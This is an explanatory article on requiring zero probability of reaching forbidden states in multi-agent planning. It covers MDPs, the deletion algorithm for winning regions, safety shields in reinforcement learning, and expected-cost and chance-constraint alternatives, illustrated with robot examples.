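# Requiring zero probability of reaching forbidden states in multi-agent planning

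## What it means for several agents to reach a bad state with probability zero

In multi-agent planning, a planner chooses in advance how several robots, vehicles or programs will act in a partly random world. Besides achieving a goal, the plan often has to avoid certain joint situations, such as two drones occupying the same cell of airspace or a rescue robot being out of radio range of its partner. A zero-probability rule is the strictest probabilistic version of this requirement. The probability that agents following the plan ever enter a forbidden situation must be exactly zero.

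To state the rule exactly, we need a model of how actions lead to outcomes and an assumption about what the other agents may do. We also need to be careful with "probability zero", which does not always mean "impossible".

### Markov decision processes and policies

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set $S$ of states, a set $A$ of actions and a transition function $P$, where $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. That probability depends only on $s$ and $a$, not on how the process reached $s$. The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with probability above zero, so the support of $P(\cdot \mid s,a)$ is the set of states that could come next.

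A policy $\sigma$ is a rule that gives the agent's next action, possibly at random, from what the agent has seen. Fixing a policy removes every choice from the model and leaves a Markov chain, a process that moves by chance alone:

$$P_\sigma(s' \mid s) = \sum_{a} \sigma(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a).$$

This formula is for a policy that looks only at the current state. A policy with memory also yields a chain, as described in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020), but that chain's states are whole histories. In either chain, every event about the run has a definite probability, including events with no deadline, such as "the robot falls down the stairs at some point".

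Suppose a robot stands in a corridor with a stairwell beside it. If it moves carefully, it reaches the door with probability 0.5 and otherwise stays where it is. If it moves fast, it reaches the door with probability 0.9 and falls down the stairwell with probability 0.1. Let the policy choose "fast" with probability $p$ at every step, and let $q$ be the probability of ever falling. Then

$$q = 0.1\,p + 0.5\,(1-p)\,q, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{0.2\,p}{1+p}.$$

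A robot that always moves fast falls with probability 0.1, and one that moves fast one time in a hundred falls with probability about 0.002. Only $p = 0$ gives zero. Making the stairwell a hundred times less likely shrinks every positive risk but doesn't change which $p$ gives zero. Junges and colleagues point out that, for rules of this type in general, the answer depends on the model's graph, meaning which states can follow which under each action, and not on the sizes of the probabilities.

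### Joint states and joint actions

With several agents, the state describes all of them together and an action is a tuple with one entry per agent. If agent $i$ has the action set $A_i$, the set of joint actions is $A = A_1 \times \dots \times A_n$, and all agents move in the same step. *Laser Learning Environment* (2024) attributes this model, the multi-agent MDP, to Craig Boutilier's 1996 work. *Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks* (2022) describes it as "just an MDP" in which several agents share the work of selecting the action. Ordinary MDP methods can solve it in principle, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, as *Scalable Anytime Planning for Multi-Agent MDPs* (2021) notes. Ten agents with three moves each already have $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ joint actions.

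The one real difference from a single agent is that several agents may draw their random choices separately, in which case the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities. If two robots each flip a coin to choose between left and right, they will disagree half the time. A single controller could flip one coin for both of them so that they always agree.

### The avoid set and the reach-avoid specification

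Some safety rules concern one agent at a time. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a survey of robot teams, calls these rules local and gives the examples of avoiding obstacles and staying within limits on speed or torque. A global rule depends on the joint state. The survey's examples are a minimum distance between every two robots and a communication network that stays connected, in which two robots are linked only if they are within a radius $R$ of each other. Nobody can check either of these from one robot's position alone.

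Let AVOID be the set of joint states that the specification forbids. The zero-probability rule is then

$$\Pr\nolimits^{\sigma}(\text{ever reach AVOID}) = 0.$$

Because the rule covers whether the agents ever reach AVOID, the risks at each step accumulate. A policy that runs an independent one-in-a-million risk at every step has a 63 per cent chance of having failed after a million steps, and if it runs forever it fails with probability one. We can also write the rule as "the agents stay outside AVOID forever with probability one", because a run always stays in the safe states exactly when it never reaches AVOID. *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Reachability and Safety Games* (2012) states this duality formally.

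Many systems can satisfy such a rule by standing still. So planners usually add a second set, REACH, and ask for a policy with

$$\Pr\nolimits^{\sigma}(\text{AVOID}) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr\nolimits^{\sigma}(\text{REACH}) = 1.$$

This is the reach-avoid specification as Junges and colleagues use it. They assume that the two sets are disjoint and that every state in them is absorbing, meaning the process never leaves it. A visit to an avoid state is therefore final in the model, even if the agents could recover in reality. The careful robot in the corridor meets both requirements, since it never falls and it reaches the door with probability one. The states from which some policy meets the specification form the winning region, which a search over the model's graph can find.

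### Teammates, agents with known habits, and opponents

So far $\sigma$ has stood for the behaviour of all the agents. Usually the planner controls only some of them, and the exact requirement depends on the assumptions made about the others.

The easiest case is when the same planner chooses both agents' policies. The rule can then be satisfied if some pair of policies $(\sigma_1, \sigma_2)$ gives probability zero of reaching a forbidden state. Each agent can rely on the other to do its part, so a manoeuvre that would be reckless alone may be perfectly safe.

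An agent with known habits follows a policy $h$ that the planner knows and cannot change: a factory machine with a published controller, say, or a person whose behaviour somebody has modelled. Its actions become part of the world's chance,

$$P_h(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b h(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b),$$

and our agent faces an ordinary MDP again. *Efficient Planning in Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2023) works through a two-agent example of this reduction, in which the first agent's best action changes with the policy of the second.

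An opponent may do anything it is able to do, so we need a policy $\sigma$ that gives probability zero of reaching a bad state against every opponent policy $\tau$. The opponent need not be malicious, since a cautious designer may treat any unfamiliar agent this way. It matters which side commits to its policy first. *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes two robots that must push an object past a sliding door. At each step the environment opens the left or the right side. If both robots push towards the open side, they succeed; if both push towards the closed side, they try again; if they push in different directions, the object breaks. When the robots commit first, each with its own private coin, the environment can hold their chance of success to at most 1/3. When the environment commits first, both robots can keep pushing towards a side that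 it sometimes opens, and they succeed with probability one. The paper uses the pessimistic order, in which the robots commit first, and the usual definition of safety against an opponent likewise makes $\sigma$ commit before $\tau$.

For avoiding forbidden states, the rule depends only on which actions have positive probability. An agent whose habits give every available action some positive probability therefore restricts us exactly as much as an opponent does. A pedestrian who steps into the road one time in ten thousand counts the same as one who is trying to get hit. Knowing an agent's habits helps with avoidance only where they rule out an action altogether. It helps far more with reaching a goal. If the sliding door follows a fair coin, two robots that always push left get through almost surely, whereas an opponent would keep the left side closed.

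In an intermediate case, the other agent has fixed habits that the planner does not know. Brice and colleagues show that a team may then do strictly better with memory than without it, because memory lets the team watch the other agent and learn its habits before committing itself.

### Sure, almost-sure and limit-sure

Researchers who study games of this kind distinguish three strengths of guarantee. A policy satisfies a requirement surely if every run that the policy and the model allow satisfies it, including runs that have probability zero. It satisfies the requirement almost surely if the probability of satisfying it is one. Agents can satisfy a requirement limit-surely if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, they have a policy that succeeds with probability above $1 - \varepsilon$. They may need a different policy for each $\varepsilon$, and possibly none of these policies succeeds with probability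 one. If there is an opponent, each guarantee has to hold against everything the opponent might do.

Coin tosses show the difference between reaching a goal surely and reaching it almost surely. Suppose a gate opens when a fair coin lands heads, and the agent tosses until it does. The probability of no heads in $n$ tosses is $2^{-n}$, which is about one in a thousand after ten tosses and one in a million after twenty. In the limit it is zero, so the agent gets through almost surely. It does not get through surely, because the model allows an endless run of tails. No finite run of tails proves failure, since the next toss can still be heads.

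The gap between almost-sure and limit-sure is stranger, and it takes several agents to produce it in the next example. In Brice, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness*, two robots want to get through a guarded door. Each round, each robot crosses or hides while a guard scans one of them. If both cross, they jam in the doorway and break. If exactly one crosses and the guard is scanning the other, the team wins. In all other cases they try again. Let each robot cross with probability $\varepsilon$, using its own coin. In any round the team wins with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ and breaks with probability $\varepsilon^2$, whichever robot the guard scans, so

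$$\Pr(\text{win}) = \frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon^2} = 1-\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the team wins 99 times in 100, after 100 rounds on average. A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes the team safer but slower, and at $\varepsilon = 0$ no robot ever crosses. The robots can therefore win limit-surely but not almost surely. The task has no solution as a reach-avoid problem with the broken state in AVOID. If the robots could share one hidden coin that decides which of them crosses, they would never jam and would win almost surely.

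### Why the three coincide for avoidance

When the sets of states and actions are finite, the distinctions disappear for pure avoidance. Suppose a policy avoids AVOID almost surely, but some run that the policy and the model allow enters AVOID for the first time at step $n$. Up to that step, the run contains finitely many choices and transitions, each with positive probability, since otherwise the run would not be possible. The probability of reaching AVOID is at least the product of these probabilities, which is positive because it has finitely many positive factors. This contradicts almost-sure avoidance, so no such run exists and the policy avoids AVOID surely.

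The same reasoning fails for the coin because no finite part of a run is enough to establish that the run never reaches the goal. The probability of tossing tails forever is an infinite product of halves, which is zero.

When there are infinitely many possible outcomes, an event with probability zero can still happen. Suppose the strength of a gust of wind can be any real number in an interval, with all values equally likely. Each exact value has probability zero, yet one of them will occur. If a drone crashes at only one exact strength, its probability of crashing is zero, but it could still crash.

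The argument also shows that if a randomised team policy avoids AVOID almost surely, then each agent can replace its random choice with any single action to which it gave positive probability, and the resulting deterministic policy is safe too. Brice and colleagues use this fact in their proof. It means that a team that only needs to avoid forbidden states gains nothing from randomness, whether shared or private.

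Limit-sure avoidance is also the same notion, as Brice and colleagues prove for teams without shared randomness. A rough estimate makes the result plausible. Let $\eta$ be the smallest positive transition probability in the model, and let the opponent choose uniformly at random among $m$ actions. If the agents cannot guarantee safety from the starting state, then at every step, whatever they do, the process moves closer to AVOID with probability at least $\eta/m$. It needs at most $|S|$ such moves in a row to get there. The risk is therefore at least $(\eta/m)^{|S|}$ under every policy, a bound that may be tiny but is fixed. So if the agents can push the risk of a bad state as close to zero as they like, some policy brings it to exactly zero. The robots at the guarded door fit this pattern, because they can always avoid the risk by hiding forever. If they must also get through the door, they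 can make the risk small but not zero.

### A leader and a follower on a line

A small case has all of these ingredients. A leader and a follower stand on whole-number positions along a line. In each step both move by $-1$, $0$ or $+1$ at the same moment, so neither sees the other's current move before choosing its own. Let the gap $z$ be the leader's position minus the follower's. If the leader moves by $u$ and the follower by $v$, the new gap is

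$$z' = z + u - v.$$

The nine joint actions produce five possible changes in the gap, from $-2$ to $+2$. The follower must always stay within distance $D$ of the leader, so AVOID is the set of joint states with $|z| > D$. For two robots with a radio range of $D$, this is the connectivity rule in the survey by Garg and colleagues.

The problem has finitely many states even if the line is endless, because the rule depends only on the gap, and every gap larger than $D$ in size can share a single absorbing state, "lost". There are $2D+1$ permitted gaps and one forbidden state, so $D = 3$ gives eight states. Movement is deterministic, so any randomness comes from the two agents' choices.

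The leader can be any of the three kinds of companion. It may be a teammate whose moves the planner chooses along with the follower's. It may have habits, such as stepping forward with probability 0.7, standing still with probability 0.3 and never stepping back. Or it may be an opponent, free to use all three moves. Under the rule, a leader that also steps back one time in a thousand counts as an opponent too. In each version the rule applies to the pair. If the gap is exactly $D$ and the leader steps forward, the rule is broken if the follower stands still but not if it steps forward as well.

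## The case for forbidding bad states outright

The zero-probability rule comes from formal verification, a branch of computer science where researchers prove that a system meets its specification instead of testing it on examples. They justify the rule by what a planner can compute, not by treating a collision as infinitely bad. When the permitted probability is exactly zero, a short procedure finds every joint state from which the agents can stay safe, and checking each step is then enough to keep them safe forever. If the planner permits some risk, the current state alone no longer determines whether a step is acceptable.

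### The deletion algorithm

Suppose that one planner chooses the joint action and sees the whole joint state. The algorithm starts with every state that the specification permits and throws out whatever could go wrong:

1. Put every state outside AVOID into a set $W$.
2. Delete every action that has a positive probability of leading outside $W$.
3. Remove from $W$ every state that has no action left.
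4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

In symbols, the set shrinks as follows:

$$W_0 = S \setminus \text{AVOID}, \qquad W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : \operatorname{supp} P(\cdot \mid s,a) \subseteq W_k \text{ for some action } a \,\}.$$

The algorithm must stop, because it has only finitely many states and actions to delete. The states that remain form the winning region for avoidance.

The repetition matters because a bad state can become unavoidable well before the agents reach it. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the example of a car heading for a cliff, where the car has to brake long before the edge. The first round deletes the states from which the next step may take the car over, the second deletes the states that may lead to those, and so on back to the last point where braking still works.

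If some of the agents are opponents, step 2 keeps an action only if no move by the opponents can take the process outside $W$. The rest of the algorithm stays the same.

### Two robots in an aisle

Two warehouse robots share a narrow aisle, and one planner controls both. Their joint state is "apart", "facing", "passing" or "contact", and AVOID contains only "contact". When the robots are apart, their only action is to carry on working, which leads to "apart" or "facing". When they are facing, they can wait, which leads to "apart", or pass, which leads to "passing". When they are passing, they can only keep going, which leads to "apart" with probability 0.999 and to "contact" with probability 0.001.

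| Round | Actions deleted | States deleted | $W$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | none | apart, facing, passing |
| 1 | "keep going" in "passing" | passing | apart, facing |
| 2 | "pass" in "facing" | none | apart, facing |
| 3 | none | none | apart, facing |

The action "pass" remains after the first round because it leads with certainty to a state that the specification permits. It is removed in the second round because that state, "passing", has been removed. The robots may still meet in the aisle, but they then have to wait.

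### The size of the risk drops out

As with the stairwell in the corridor, it matters only whether the risk is positive. The table would be the same if the contact probability were one half or one in a trillion. This holds for a much wider class of problems. *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games* (Doyen and Guha, 2026) studies games in which one requirement must hold on every run and another with probability one. Whether a player can win such a game doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so a list of the possible moves and who makes them fully describes the problem.

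Under the zero-probability rule, a designer needs to know only whether two robots can touch in the aisle, not how often they do. A rule that permits some probability above zero requires estimates of the actual probabilities, and those estimates contain errors. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) show in experiments that a safety filter built on estimated probabilities can violate the limit it is meant to enforce. They replace each estimate with a range that contains the true probability with high confidence, and plan for the worst value in that range. Under the zero-probability rule, a designer can more simply add to the model every transition that cannot be ruled out. Alshiekh and colleagues require their models to allow everything the real system can do, though the models may also allow things it never does.

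The main complaint against the rule is that it is too strict. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, point out that a filter of this kind may block most actions, because it blocks any action with even a tiny probability of leading to a bad state. If the model gives every action some chance of failure, the algorithm deletes every action. The rule is therefore most useful where the model gives some actions exactly zero probability of failure, such as moves on a grid whose cells the robots reserve in advance.

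### One largest winning region

Agents can stay in a set of states forever if every state in it has an action that cannot lead out of the set. Merging two such sets gives another, because each state still has an action that cannot lead outside the merged set. Merging all such sets therefore gives the largest one.

The deletion algorithm finds exactly this set. Suppose it deletes states from some set in which the agents can stay forever, and consider the first one it deletes. The algorithm must have ruled out the action that kept the agents in the set, because that action could lead to a state it had already removed. But the action leads only to states in the set, and the algorithm had not yet removed any of them. This is a contradiction, so the algorithm never deletes a state that it could have kept.

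Agents in a deleted state have a positive probability of reaching AVOID, whatever policy they follow. Every action there has a positive probability of leading to AVOID or to a state that the algorithm deleted earlier, and a finite chain of such steps ends in AVOID.

A planner can therefore compute a single winning region and keep it, since the region doesn't depend on the rewards, the agents' policy or their starting state. Junges and colleagues note that a largest winning region need not exist when the required probability is something other than zero or one, because whether a policy is acceptable then depends on its total risk.

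### A filter that blocks nothing needlessly

From the winning region, the planner can read off which actions to allow in each state:

$$\text{allowed}(s) = \{\, a : \operatorname{supp} P(\cdot \mid s,a) \subseteq W \,\}.$$

A shield is a filter that enforces this list at every step. In the aisle, it allows only "wait" when the robots face each other. The program choosing the actions can be anything, including a neural network still in training. If the agents start in $W$ and take only allowed actions, they never leave $W$ and so never reach AVOID.

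Conversely, a policy with a positive probability of ever taking a forbidden action may land outside $W$, where every policy carries some risk of reaching a forbidden state. With full observation, the safe policies are therefore exactly those that use only allowed actions, so the shield never interferes with a policy that was already safe.

Heck and colleagues call a shield safe if it turns every policy into a safe one, and permissive if it leaves every safe policy unchanged. At a threshold of zero, one shield has both properties. They prove that for every threshold strictly between zero and one, there is a five-state process for which no shield has both.

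The proof uses an example in which a fair coin sends an agent into one of two rooms. In each room the agent can act safely or act recklessly, which always causes an accident. The highest permitted probability of an accident is 0.5, so a policy that is reckless in only one of the rooms is acceptable, but a policy that is reckless in both is not. Suppose the agent is in the first room and is about to act recklessly. Whether the shield should block the action depends on what the agent would have done in the second room, which this run will never visit. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with the acceptable policy that is reckless only in the first room. If it allows the action, it must block reckless actions in the second room, and then it interferes with the acceptable policy that is reckless only there.

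A second example from Heck and colleagues shows why a positive threshold also requires memory. An agent passes three points, each with a 10 per cent risk of disaster. It can avoid the first two risks but not the third, and the total probability of disaster must not exceed 0.2. Taking one avoidable risk gives a total of $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, which is acceptable, while taking both gives $1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$, which is not. Whether the agent can take the second risk therefore depends on whether it took the first. Under the zero-probability rule, the agent does not need to remember earlier risks, because past caution never permits a later one.

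The advantage is somewhat narrower than it appears from the impossibility proof. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues construct a shield for positive thresholds that is both safe and fully permissive, under mild assumptions. Their shield requires the agent to declare, with each action, how it divides its remaining risk budget among the possible next states. In the two-room example, the agent could assign a budget of 1 to the first room and 0 to the second. The average is 0.5, which is within the limit, so the shield permits recklessness in the first room only. The impossibility result therefore applies to shields that receive only the agent's choice of actions. A shield for the zero-probability rule needs no such declaration, so it also works with agents that weren't designed to use risk budgets.

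Whether a shield blocks an action needlessly also depends on the model. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank that must stay below 100 litres. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second, the outflow is between 0 and 1 litre per second, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. If the controller opens the valve at 94 litres, up to 6 litres may flow in before it can close the valve again, which would bring the tank to 100. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Usually some water would have flowed out and the tank would have stayed below 100 litres, but the model doesn't exclude the bad case. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that whenever their shield blocks an action, some process consistent with the model and with everything observed so far would make that action unsafe, so a more detailed model could allow the shield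 to permit more actions.

With several agents, this shield works on joint actions, so it assumes a controller that chooses for all of them. If each agent chooses alone, the planner has to divide the list of allowed joint actions into a separate list for each agent, which is harder.

### Filtering before or after the choice

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put a shield. A preemptive shield acts before the agent chooses, giving it a list of allowed actions to pick from. A post-posed shield acts after the agent chooses and replaces any disallowed choice with an allowed action. When the robots face each other in the aisle, a preemptive shield would offer them only "wait", and a post-posed shield would change "pass" to "wait".

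A preemptive shield removes the unsafe actions from the agent's Markov decision process. The result is still an ordinary Markov decision process, so a learning method that is guaranteed to converge on such processes converges here too. A post-posed shield is practical because the designer can attach it to a finished controller without changing the controller.

When a post-posed shield replaces an agent's action during learning, the designer must decide what reward to give the action the agent proposed. Suppose the agent proposes "pass" and the shield makes the robots wait. The designer can punish the proposal, so that the agent learns to avoid it without a collision. Or the designer can give "pass" the reward that waiting received, but then the agent has no reason to stop proposing it. Either way, the trained agent may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after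 training. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranking of several actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. This gives the agent more influence over the replacement and lets it learn about several actions in one step.

### From supervisory control to reinforcement learning

Control engineers worked out the core of this method in the 1980s for systems in which separate events follow one another, such as factory lines. A supervisor can disable some events, like the start of a machine, but not others, like a breakdown. Ramadge and Wonham, in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, asked when a supervisor can keep such a system within its legal sequences of events. They reduced the question to finding the largest set of legal sequences that is controllable, meaning that no event beyond the supervisor's control can lead out of it. Wonham and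 Ramadge, in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, showed how to compute this set for systems with finitely many states. They used the deletion algorithm on sequences of events instead of states, starting with all the legal sequences and repeating the same shrinking operation until nothing changes.

Researchers who study games on graphs compute the same region by working backward from the bad states. They keep adding every state from which the opponent and chance together can force a positive probability of reaching a bad state. Doyen and Guha use the standard term "attractor" for the resulting set. The states outside it form a "trap", which the opponent and chance cannot make the player leave. In a safety game, where the player's only aim is to stay among the safe states, the trap is the winning region.

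Alshiekh and colleagues credit a 2015 paper by Bloem and three co-authors with the idea of attaching a shield to a running system. They adapted it to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. An agent that starts with no knowledge of its surroundings can find out that an action is disastrous only by taking it. If the safety rule has to hold during training as well, that knowledge must come from outside, and the shield supplies it. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for an approximate safety model the main downside of their method, but they argue that any method would need one where the permitted actions depend on the state of the surroundings.

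The method was tested in small simulations. In one, a robot had to visit marked areas of a grid without hitting the walls or another agent that circled the centre. Computing the shield took 0.6 seconds. Only the unshielded learners collected negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. On a second grid, an unshielded learner given a large penalty for unsafe actions ended up with a lower reward than both the shielded learner and an unshielded learner without the large penalty. In a driving simulation, the shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.

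The absence of crashes in the grid tests is weak evidence, since the shield used an exact model of the grid and could hardly have failed. The learning speed is stronger evidence. The agent learned faster with the shield, even though having fewer options could well have slowed it down.

The amount of computation needed for a shield depends on the size of the safety model, and the number of joint states grows quickly with the number of agents. However, the shield needs only the part of the state that bears on safety. The aisle example has four states because it leaves out the robots' cargo, battery levels and exact positions. Recent software has also removed much of the manual work. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the safety model automatically from a simulated grid world and computes the shield once, before training begins. Its examples include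 a slippery path beside lava and a grid with an adversary that tries to catch the agent.

### Staying safe and never arriving

A shield that only enforces avoidance lets the agents stand still forever, so the requirement must also include reaching the goal. Suppose the robots in the aisle have a third action in the state "facing", called "detour", in which one robot backs out and tries the next aisle. With probability 0.5, both robots complete their deliveries and reach the goal state. Otherwise the next aisle is blocked, and the robots are apart again. The shield allows both "wait" and "detour", so robots that always wait satisfy it without delivering anything.

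To account for the goal, the planner also deletes, in each round, every state from which no sequence of remaining actions can lead to the goal. This guarantees that the goal stays reachable, but it doesn't make the agents go there. In the aisle with the detour, this extra step deletes no more states, and the robots can still wait forever.

Junges and colleagues close this gap with a fairness condition. A policy is fair if it takes every allowed action infinitely often in every state that a run visits infinitely often. They prove that any fair policy behind a shield for the full reach-avoid specification reaches the goal with probability one. They state the result for agents with partial observation, but the reason is easiest to see with full observation. Because there are only finitely many states, a run that never reached the goal would visit some state infinitely often. Fairness would make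 the policy take every allowed action there infinitely often, so each possible next state would almost surely also occur infinitely often. Repeating this argument for each state along a path to the goal shows that the run almost surely reaches it.

Robots that choose "detour" with probability 0.01 at each meeting are fair and will almost surely complete their deliveries, but they will need 200 meetings on average. Fairness guarantees arrival without limiting how long it takes. When Junges and colleagues let shielded agents move at random through several grid worlds, every run avoided the bad states and reached the target, though only after many steps.

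They remark that most policies in reinforcement learning are fair because they choose at random among all the actions. This is a reasonable description of an agent that is still exploring. After training, however, designers often make the agent always take the action it rates highest, so a robot that rates waiting highest would wait forever. Keeping a small probability on every allowed action prevents this. It does not make the agent less safe, because under the zero-probability rule every allowed action is safe.

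No fairness condition helps if the only way to the goal is forbidden. If there were no detour and the robots' goal were to get past each other, deleting "pass" would leave no path to the goal. The algorithm would then delete "facing" and "apart" as well and return an empty region. The designer would know, before any robot moved, that this aisle cannot satisfy the specification, and would have to widen the aisle, change the goal or accept some risk of contact.

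## The case for expected cost and for limits on the probability of failure

A designer who accepts some risk of contact in the aisle has to say how much. The designer can give each contact a cost and control the average cost over all possible runs, or set a maximum probability of contact per run, such as one in a thousand. Either method can still produce a plan when no plan is free of risk, and lets the planner accept a small risk for a large gain.

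### Penalties and budgets

Most planning and learning methods maximise the expected discounted reward,

$$\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $r$ is the reward for one step. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number slightly below one that makes later rewards count for less and keeps the sum finite. The simplest way to include safety is to subtract a penalty $\lambda\, c(s_t,a_t)$ from each reward, where $c$ might be 1 for a contact and 0 otherwise. The result is still an ordinary Markov decision process, so every existing method applies. But the designer has to choose $\lambda$, and it is hard to predict how many contacts a given penalty will lead to.

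A constrained Markov decision process keeps the cost separate and limits it directly:

$$\max_\sigma\ \mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

This upper limit is an expected-cost constraint. The designer states a budget $d$, and the planner looks for the best policy within it.

If the model is known, the problem is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Low and colleagues, 2024) shows this for runs of fixed length without discounting. Let $q_t(s,a)$ be the probability that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. The expected reward is the sum of $q_t(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over all steps, states and actions, and the expected cost has the same form. Both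 are linear in $q$, and so is the condition that the probability of being in a state equals the probability of having moved into it. Dividing the optimal $q_t(s,a)$ by its sum over all actions in $s$ gives the probability of choosing $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$.

Under a limit on expected cost, the best policy may have to choose at random. Suppose robots that touch in the aisle are only scraped and can keep working. Passing saves a minute compared with waiting but causes a scrape with probability 0.001, and the limit is 0.00025 expected scrapes per meeting. Always passing would exceed the limit, so the best policy passes with probability 0.25 at each meeting. A team that only has to avoid forbidden states never needs to randomize in this way.

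### Learning the price of a violation

When the model is unknown or too large for a linear program, a learner can find the right penalty by trial and error. The standard method uses a Lagrange multiplier, a number $\lambda \ge 0$ that acts as the price of one unit of cost. With $R$ for the total reward of a run and $C$ for its total cost, the learner works on

$$L(\sigma,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_\sigma[R] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\sigma[C] - d\big).$$

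It alternates between two steps. First it improves the policy for the current price, using any reinforcement learning method. Then it measures the average cost $\hat C$ of recent runs and adjusts the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat C - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. The price rises while the agents exceed the budget and falls while they stay below it. If they would stay within the budget anyway, the price falls to zero.

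In the aisle, passing saves one minute but adds a penalty of $0.001\lambda$ minutes, so it is worthwhile as long as $\lambda$ is below 1,000 minutes per scrape. Suppose the learner always finds the best policy for the current $\lambda$. The robots exceed the budget by 0.00075 per meeting while they pass and stay 0.00025 below it while they wait, so $\lambda$ rises three times as fast as it falls. It ends up oscillating around 1,000, with the robots passing in a quarter of the rounds.

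Averaged over training, this is the optimal policy. But in any single round the robots either always pass or never pass, so a designer who stops training and keeps the latest policy may get one with four times the allowed expected number of scrapes. Averaging over many rounds avoids this. The designer can also see from the penalty per scrape that allowing one more expected scrape would save about 1,000 minutes.

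With several agents, a shared price can split one large problem into many small ones. Suppose a fleet of electric cars has a budget for the expected number of fast charges. The total cost is the sum of the cars' separate costs $C_i$. If the reward is also a sum and the cars' batteries do not affect one another, then

$$L = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[R_i - \lambda C_i\big] + \lambda d,$$

and each car can maximise its own term without knowing what the others do. A coordinator only has to measure the total, adjust the price and announce it. Doubling the fleet then doubles the number of small problems, whereas it would square the number of joint states.

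The cost of a collision can't be split in this way because it depends on where both robots are. The robots can still use the same penalty per unit of cost, but each has to estimate how its actions affect the joint cost while the other is also changing its behaviour.

### A probability is also an expectation

A probability limit, or chance constraint, requires

$$\Pr\nolimits^\sigma(\text{reach AVOID}) \le p$$

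for some $p$ above zero. To see how this relates to expected cost, let $I$ be 1 for a run that enters AVOID and 0 for any other run. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\sigma[I] = 1\cdot\Pr\nolimits^\sigma(\text{reach AVOID}) + 0\cdot\Pr\nolimits^\sigma(\text{never reach AVOID}) = \Pr\nolimits^\sigma(\text{reach AVOID}).$$

A probability limit is therefore an expected-cost constraint with cost $I$ and upper bound $p$. The planner assigns an undiscounted cost of 1 when a run first enters AVOID and 0 at every other step, and can then use the same linear program or multiplier.

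Kalagarla and colleagues use this idea for more complicated missions, such as visiting one place before another while avoiding a third. They add to the model a small automaton that records how much of the mission the agent has completed. The agent receives a reward of 1 at the end of the run only if the mission succeeded, so the expected reward equals the probability of success.

For a team, Casselman, Vinod and Li (2024), in *Multi-agent Reach-avoid MDP via Potential Games and Low-rank Policy Structure*, multiply many indicators together. One indicator for each agent is 1 if that agent ends in its target set, and one for each pair of agents at each step is 1 if the two are in different places. A single failure makes the whole product zero. For the leader and the follower, the corresponding product over $T$ steps is

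$$\prod_{t=0}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big(|z_t| \le D\big),$$

and its expectation is the probability that the follower stays within distance $D$ throughout. A planner can maximise such an expectation by working backwards from the last step.

Whether a limit on expected cost also limits the probability of failure depends on how the cost is defined. If each step in a forbidden state adds 1 to the cost, the expected cost is the expected number of violations. An expected number of 0.1 could mean one violation in 10 per cent of runs, or ten violations in each of 1 per cent of runs. The probability of at least one violation never exceeds the expected number, so limiting the number to $p$ also keeps the probability within $p$, but it may exclude acceptable policies. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, however, a violation at step 200 counts as only 0.13 of a violation, so a limit of $p$ on the discounted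 number may permit a probability above $p$.

An expected-cost constraint can also account for severity. It can assign a cost of 1 to a scrape and 1,000 to a wreck, while a probability limit treats them alike if both are in AVOID. But the expected-cost constraint then allows an occasional wreck if that prevents enough scrapes. A designer who finds this unacceptable can impose several limits at once, each with its own multiplier.

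Costs can also be useful alongside a strict safety rule. In his doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) notes that the usual definition of minimal interference gives every intervention the same importance. He suggests assigning each intervention a cost and looking for the shield that meets the requirement at the lowest cost.

### When no plan is perfect

Often no plan can remove the risk of failure. In one of the tests by Kalagarla and colleagues, two simulated robots on a four-by-four grid each had 15 steps to reach its own goal while avoiding its own obstacle. One robot moved in its chosen direction with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.8; otherwise they slipped sideways. Any move that could reach a goal could also miss it, so no policy guaranteed arrival in time. A planner that required certainty would have found no solution, and could not have ranked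 a policy that succeeds 99 per cent of the time above one that never moves.

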